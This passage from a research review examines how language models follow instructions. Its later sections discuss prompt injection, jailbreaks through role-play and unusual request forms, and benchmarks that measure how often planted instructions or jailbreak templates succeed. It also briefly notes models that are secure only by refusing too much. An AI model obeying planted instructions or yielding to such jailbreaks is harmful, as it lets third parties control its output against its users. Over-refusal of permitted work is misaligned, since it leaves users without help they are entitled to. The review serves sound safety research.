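Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models follow instructions by coordinating many separate skills, with no universal mechanism. The evidence supports part of this. Whether a text meets a structural constraint, such as a word limit, seems to be detectable in early layers, and whether it meets a semantic one, such as sounding formal, in later layers.

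But the models were given a fixed set of replies, many of them from other models or from published text. The probes therefore measured whether a model's internal state reflects that a given reply fits the request, which is different from how the model produces such a reply. The removal test has the same limit. Rocchetti and Ferrara call it causal, but they measured its effect on another probe and did not check whether the model's own replies changed.

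Some probes' tasks may also have been easy. The character limits ranged from 30 to 280, so a rough estimate of length would separate many correct replies from incorrect ones. In Qwen, text written without an instruction often registered more strongly on the probes' directions than the instruction tasks did. Rocchetti and Ferrara take this to mean that those probes had learned general features of language.

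### Is success predictable before the reply?

Rocchetti and Ferrara also report that their probes performed at chance until the reply began, then scored between 85% and 95%. They infer that models monitor a constraint while writing and don't plan for it. But their design made chance performance before the reply almost inevitable, because they paired the same prompts with equal numbers of right and wrong replies. A model's activations before a reply can't depend on which reply the researchers are about to insert.

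*Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairer test, which uses the models' own replies. The researchers combined five types of IFEval instruction with the same 100 tasks and gave them to four models of up to 13 billion parameters. They then trained a probe to predict from the activations at the end of the prompt whether the reply would comply. On new tasks with familiar types of instruction, the probe's AUC was 0.74 to 0.88, where chance is 0.5. On a type of instruction missing from its training, the AUC was 0.50 to 0.56. Training the probe on more types, in an experiment that used all 25 from IFEval, didn't help.

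If the scores pool the five types of instruction, a probe could do well by recognising the type and learning how often the model fails it. Some types are harder than others, and one model, Phi-3-mini, met every instruction about keyword frequency. Such a probe would work on new tasks but fail on new types, as the results show. This explanation is simpler than the common interpretation that models represent internally, in advance, whether they will comply.

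The direction the probe found somewhat influences behaviour. Moving the activations along it raised the four models' success rates by 2 to 6 percentage points, for example from 58% to 64% for Mistral-7B, while moving them in random directions lowered the rates. Heo and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt shifted the activations along this direction more than making the instruction easier did. They checked this on only 20 prompts, all banning a keyword, but the result agrees with the behavioural evidence that wording matters.

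*Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can estimate how likely a completed reply is to have followed the instruction. It compared a probe with six existing measures of confidence, again on four models. On ordinary IFEval prompts, the AUCs were close to chance. These prompts mix several sources of uncertainty, so the researchers built controlled sets in which the wrong replies broke the instruction either plainly or subtly. The probe scored 0.72 to 0.79 on the plain errors and below 0.60 on the subtle ones.

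The activations held some information about compliance, but too little to catch the errors that a user would also be likely to miss. Punctuation instructions were a partial exception, because although models often broke them, their confidence partly reflected the failure. This suggests that a model can have some ability to recognise whether a reply complies with an instruction even when it often fails to produce one that does.

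### Locating an instruction

*Patches of Nonlinearity* looks for the instruction itself inside OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whereas the probes described so far looked for signs of compliance. It studies each model before tuning, after instruction tuning, and after further training on preferred and rejected responses. Some of its tasks come in pairs that share a query but have different instructions. For example, one instruction asks for the antonym of "hot" and the other asks for its comparative.

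The method, activation patching, has four steps:

1. Run the model on the instruction and the query, and save the activations at the instruction's last token, usually a full stop.
2. Run it on a filler token followed by the same query, so that nothing tells it what to do.
3. Repeat the second run with the saved activations, from one or two layers, in place of the filler's.
4. Measure how far the right answer rises in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

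Saved activations from particular layers raised the right answer's rank, so a usable summary of the instruction, which the study calls an instruction vector, exists before the model reads the query. This result is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because the information changes the model's output.

*Patches of Nonlinearity* reports that two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. If so, testing one layer at a time would underestimate each. However, the significance test behind this claim appears to contain an error. It scores each sample 1 if the joint effect is at least as large as the sum and 0 if not, so the average should be compared with 0.5. The published statistics, many of them near −1,000, match a comparison with 50, which makes every result look overwhelming. For one of the paper's main examples, layers 3 and 7 in the smaller instruction-tuned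 model on the question of whether an animal can fly, the published statistic then implies that the joint effect was at least as large as the sum in about 39% of samples. The average effect might still be larger than the sum, but this test doesn't establish it.

A linear probe could also identify which of the eight tasks an instruction described, with over 98% accuracy across many rephrasings, even before the models were tuned. Like the success of response tuning, this suggests that pretraining supplies much of the connection between request and response. The probe's accuracy is weak evidence of understanding, though, because a rephrased instruction for the antonym task will usually contain "antonym" or "opposite". In the 1-billion-parameter models, the researchers traced the strongest links between tokens and found that different instructions used similar attention heads in early layers and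 different ones later. They describe the instruction vector as selecting the path through the later layers.

Before looking for these vectors, the researchers checked whether the models could follow the instructions. Exact match was too strict for antonyms, since "hot" has more than one. They therefore had another model judge whether each reply was the right kind of answer, even if it was incorrect, and called this measure instructional accuracy.

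Instructional accuracy can miss failures on reversed tasks. If the instruction is to pick a wrong option and the model picks the right one, the reply is still an option letter, so a judge that checks only the kind of response would pass it. Farajidizaji and Raina's IFFR detects that failure because it compares the reply with the model's usual answer. The threshold for "following" was also low, at more than 50% of replies, and the models met it on most tasks but not all.

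### From mechanism to reliability

If models rely on separate skills, they should follow rare instructions well when a request draws on practised skills and poorly otherwise. The behavioural results roughly fit this pattern. Training on countable constraints improved performance on unfamiliar countable constraints but did little for instructions written by people. But a single general ability could also produce this pattern, as it could the Inverse IFEval scores.

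A model can still be reliable without one shared mechanism for following instructions. People use different skills to count words and to judge tone, and can do either on request. To follow a rare instruction, a model must have the necessary skills and apply the right ones together. Rocchetti and Ferrara leave combinations of instructions to future work, giving the example of a formal email under 50 words that avoids the word "meeting". Many unusual requests are probably new combinations of familiar demands like these.

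Internal measurements could be most useful for studying failures that behavioural tests have already isolated. Researchers could take items that a model answers correctly under the normal instruction but answers the same way when the instruction is reversed, and check whether its activations distinguish the two instructions. If they do, patching in activations from a wording that the model follows would show whether the reversed instruction had been represented but had not affected the reply. The studies reviewed here mostly used ordinary requests, so they offer little direct evidence about instructions that conflict with a model's prior.

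The size of the models tested also limits these conclusions. Rocchetti and Ferrara's largest model has 8 billion parameters, and in the Qwen3.5 tests, models of about that size still failed many reversals that the 27-billion-parameter model handled. Waldis and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the information that probes could read from the reply's tokens grew by 46%, compared with 30% for the text being judged. Larger models may therefore differ most from smaller ones at the stage where instructions have their effect. For the leading closed models, only the developers can take these measurements.

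## Whether failures on rare instructions reveal exploitable weaknesses

When a model uses bullet points after a user has ruled them out, it is usually just annoying. A similar failure matters more if someone can cause it on purpose to make the model break a safety rule. But many attacks work because the model does follow an instruction, so better instruction following can make some of them easier. A model that handles unusual instructions badly is therefore not necessarily easy to attack.

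### From gaps in training to exploitation

The argument that rare requests create security problems has four steps:

1. Training covers some kinds of request well and others poorly, so a model's responses to rare requests are less reliable.
2. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, has gaps of its own, because its examples can't include every form that a request might take.
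3. These gaps fall in different places. A model learns from a huge variety of text in pretraining, so it may understand a request in a form that its safety training never included.
4. Someone who finds such a form can get a response that the model would have refused to give to a plain request.

The tests of reversed and unusual instructions are good evidence for the claim about reliability. The claim about safety training needs more care, because refusals can generalise. For example, Gemma-2-9B learned to refuse mainly unsafe requests from examples of refusals alone. A model may therefore still refuse unsafe requests written in a form that its safety training didn't include.

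An attacker also needs the model to understand the unusual request. If it doesn't, its failure shows a limit to its abilities that the attacker can't exploit.

### Three weaknesses

A model may ignore a legitimate rule because the rule is unusual. Suppose a museum tells its assistant to write every date with the year first, and the assistant keeps writing "4 May 1890". Nobody has attacked the system, but the museum couldn't rely on a safety rule that failed in the same way.

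A model may also follow instructions in text that should carry no authority. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page about tomatoes, and the page contains the sentence "Write your answer in capital letters". If the summary comes back in capitals, the page's author has controlled the output. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Qwen3-4B made a related mistake when it answered a question that was only quoted in its prompt.

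A model may carry out a request it was trained to refuse if the request comes in a form that its safety training didn't cover. Suppose a developer trains a quiz assistant to keep the answers secret, using only plain questions as training examples. The assistant refuses to give the answer to question four, but reveals it when a player asks for a limerick about it. This kind of failure is called a jailbreak when the request is for harmful content.

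Better instruction following should make a model less likely to ignore the museum's rule. But it could make the other two failures more likely, because a model has to be able to write in capitals or compose a limerick before anyone can exploit that ability. A single score is therefore unlikely to predict all three failures.

### Questions planted in search results

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) used only harmless planted instructions in an early study, *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*. They gave eight models 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, each with a passage containing the answer. At the end of each passage they added a different question that the model could also answer from the text. In the prompt, they told the model to ignore any instructions in the passage.

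If A is the model's accuracy on the user's questions and A′ its accuracy on the planted ones, their measure of robustness is

A / (A + A′).

It is 1 when the model answers only the user's questions and 0 when it answers only the planted ones.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 were the most robust. Among the other models, those with higher AlpacaEval scores on general requests were not consistently more robust. Llama-2-70B-Chat had the highest AlpacaEval score of the group, 92.7%, but was no more robust than some smaller models. Zephyr-7B scored 90.6% and was the least robust of all. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and models better at following instructions are not necessarily more resistant to planted instructions.

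Li and colleagues also added wording that told the model to drop its earlier instructions. This hurt the three most robust models more than the three weakest. They suggest that a model with a better grasp of its prompt can be easier to redirect, but the weakest models were already doing badly and had less room to get worse. Claude 2 and Zephyr often answered both questions, which could reflect thoroughness. The study therefore shows that models from 2023 often failed to identify which text to answer, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would have obeyed a harmful instruction.

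### When developers and users disagree

Many chat products send a model a system message containing the developer's rules and user messages containing requests. Under OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, the developer's message should take precedence when the two conflict. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models from 2024 behaved this way.

The researchers combined 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of contradictory constraints. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. They also tested each pair with the two constraints swapped between the system and user messages, which gave 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 prompts. A program checked which constraint each reply met.

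The table gives results for the shorter prompts. "Emphasis" means that the system message included an instruction to always follow the developer's constraint. The last column is for prompts with two numbered constraints and a user message specifying which had priority.

| Model | One constraint, no conflict | Developer's constraint met in a conflict | With emphasis | With numbering and stated priority |
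|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 75.1% |

Averaged over all versions of the conflict, the models met the developer's constraint 9.6% to 45.8% of the time. They could meet the constraints, and they usually chose the right one when the prompt stated which had priority. Their main problem was that they didn't reliably give the system message priority by default. The OpenAI models did best, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training on such conflicts.

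Some of these replies may not have been mistakes. In the basic version, only the type of message showed that the developer's constraint should take priority, and a person might reasonably write the short post the user asked for. Pointing out the contradiction would also have been sensible, but models did so in only 0.1% to 20.3% of replies.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Geng and colleagues also put both constraints in the user message and attributed them to sources of different status, such as a chief executive and an intern. They conclude that such cues influence models more than the system message does. Among replies that met exactly one constraint, GPT-4o mini met the developer's 47.5% of the time and the chief executive's 70.0%. However, the researchers swapped the constraints between the two sources, so a model that ignored status would score about 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met the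 chief executive's constraint only 32.4% of the time, so it clearly did not give the title priority. Claiming that 90% of experts supported a constraint had a more consistent effect, and the three models tested scored between 62.0% and 77.8%.

Position may explain part of the original result, because the system message always came first. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated these effects using 14 open-weight models and nearly 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When each line had its own message, that share was 23% to 63%. In most conflicts, the Qwen models followed a later line instead of a developer's rule at the start of the system message. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model followed the rule less often when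 it was in the system message than when the same text came first as a labelled user message. A low score on a test like *Control Illusion* may therefore reflect where the rule appeared as well as who gave it.

A model may also represent more about a conflict than its reply shows. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which tested eight models, reports that Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its activations still contained information about which side it would follow. Changing those activations raised its compliance with the developer from 13% to 53%. The paper tested this on only four conflicts about matters such as format and style, and leaves open whether the result applies to safety rules.

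### Conflicts in newer models

Many newer models handle conflicts between instructions well, although the differences between them are large. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models followed the developer's rule over a user's conflicting request 84.6% of the time, and resisted instructions planted in emails, web pages and other tool outputs 69.6% of the time. They passed more than 96% of the control tasks, which contained no conflict, so few of the failures came from a lack of basic ability.

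GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, 97.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction, while Qwen3-235B resisted only 5.4%. A model can therefore follow instructions reliably and still strongly resist planted ones.

Resistance also depended on the type of instruction planted. Models resisted 77.7% of instructions to take an unauthorised action, such as making a purchase, but only 49.8% of those that changed the form of the reply, such as its language. This may be because developers train models mainly to resist dangerous instructions. A test that plants only harmless instructions may overstate how often a model would follow a harmful one.

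A test of obedience has to check that the model is able to disobey, because a model can appear to follow a rule when it lacks the skill to break it. *I Tested LLM Agents on Simple Safety Rules*, a forum post about a 2025 pilot study, describes six small models moving through a six-by-six grid toward a goal while keeping to rules such as never stepping on a red tile. In some layouts, models kept a rule about objects mostly because they couldn't work out how to handle objects at all. Llama 4 Maverick broke the rules more often than Llama 4 Scout, apparently because it was better at picking things up. In another layout, adding a rule cut the success rate from 80% to 14%, even though a safe detour was available. With ten runs per model in each condition, these results are only suggestive.

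### The capability threshold

The same problem affects tests of jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability threshold for attacks that put a request in an unusual form. A model below the threshold can't interpret the request, so its response is harmless for reasons unrelated to safety. Once a model can interpret the request, the attack works unless safety training covers that form.

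Let u be the probability that a model can carry out a request in the unusual form, and s the probability that its safeguards stop a harmful request that it could otherwise carry out. The probability of a harmful response is then

u × (1 − s).

The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Can carry out the request (u) | Safeguards stop it (s) | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 20% | 8% |
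| Intermediate | 90% | 40% | 54% |
| Strong | 98% | 95% | 5% |

The intermediate model has better safeguards than the weak one but is much more dangerous, because it understands nine times as many of the requests. The weak and strong models look about equally safe, but only the strong one has effective safeguards. Research from 2025 on rare forms of text found that models able to read them could also refuse harmless requests.

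The best evidence that greater ability can increase the risk comes from planted instructions. In *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), models write questions and answers about a passage that may contain an instruction. One such instruction diverted Qwen3 models from their task 26% of the time at 1.7 billion parameters, 74% at 4 billion and 95% at 32 billion. The smallest model stayed on task mainly because it couldn't carry out the competing instruction. However, planted instructions to use JSON had little effect even on the largest model.

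Training can change this relationship. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compared three Llama models without special defences, and attacks with planted instructions succeeded most often against the one that followed instructions best. Training the models to resist such attacks made the attacks succeed less often against all three. In *INFUSE* (2026), planted instructions succeeded 8.4% of the time against GPT-5 Nano, 26.3% against the larger GPT-5 and 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4. The threshold would predict this rise and fall, but three models are too few to establish the pattern, and differences in training could explain it equally well.

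### What the MLCommons results show

Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then altered by known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Requests about violent crime showed the largest rise, from 1.56% to 16.67%, so the techniques evidently got past some safeguards that had nearly always worked on the plain requests.

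Role-play and similar templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and requests for a particular output structure did so 32.8% of the time. Unusual encodings, direct attempts to override the rules and small alterations to the text each produced them 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, not far above the rate for plain requests. Role-play is a familiar request that most chat models handle easily, so a request doesn't have to take a rare form to weaken a safeguard.

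Maple and colleagues suggest that the low rates for encodings may reflect the capability threshold. To check this, they would need to know how well each model could carry out harmless requests in the same encodings, which they don't report. The models might instead have understood the encoded requests and refused them.

The results by size are also hard to interpret. For the three smaller models, the attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by about 21 percentage points. Given the overall average, the average change for the five larger models must have been close to zero. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to plain requests. These models might have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered requests, or the automatic judges might have misread disguised replies. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

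On responses that people had labelled, the judges missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At these rates, they would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses, however many were safe, but they flagged only 18.65% under attack. Their error rates must therefore have been different on the benchmark, so no one can use the published rates to correct the results. The ranking of attack types is also uncertain, because the judges may misread some styles of reply more often than others.

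### Could a score on rare instructions predict security?

No study appears to show that a model's score on rare instructions predicts its security. The closest evidence comes from McCauley and colleagues. Across their 32 configurations, the score for following the developer's rules had a correlation of 0.83 with the score for resisting planted instructions, so either score accounts for about 69% of the variation in the other.

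That is a strong relationship, but most of the developer's rules were ordinary, such as avoiding a word or a topic. Both scores also measure how a model handles conflicts between sources, and greater general ability or more security training could raise both. There were also clear exceptions, such as Grok 4.20, which followed the developer's rules 92.7% of the time but resisted planted instructions only 61.2% of the time.

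A study of the link would first have to separate weak safeguards from a lack of ability. One way is to adapt the idea behind IFFR and measure how often a model carries out forbidden requests in a form it can handle when the content is harmless. Suppose model A carries out 12% of harmless requests in some unusual form and 10% of forbidden ones, while model B carries out 95% and 20%. Model A looks safer by the usual measure, but if the forbidden requests are no harder than the harmless ones, it carries out 83% (10/12) of the forbidden requests it can handle, compared with 21% (20/95) for model B. Model A's low overall rate could rise sharply if an update improved its understanding.

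The harmless requests would also reveal models that are secure only because they refuse too much. Maple and colleagues note that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". In *INFUSE*, planted instructions succeeded only 8.4% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, but they cut the model's success on the user's own tasks from 75.0% to 52.6%.

Differences in training are harder to control for, since few developers publish enough detail. An experiment would therefore be more convincing than a comparison of released models. Researchers could train copies of one model on unusual but harmless instructions and measure all three weaknesses before and after. The constraint training that Pyatkin and colleagues used for IFBench would be a good starting point, because it greatly improved performance on unfamiliar constraints. If the trained copies became easier to attack, researchers could repeat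 the training with added examples of instructions the model should ignore.

The study would also need to hold the wording, position and message type of each instruction constant, because Laddha and colleagues found that these alone can determine which instruction a model follows. The choice of benchmark also matters because models rank differently on *Inverse IFEval* than on IFEval, so one score might predict security when the other doesn't.

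Finally, the study would need many models. With eight, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and with 32 it has to exceed about 0.35. Models from one developer often share data and training methods, so 32 models from a few companies provide less evidence than 32 unrelated ones would.
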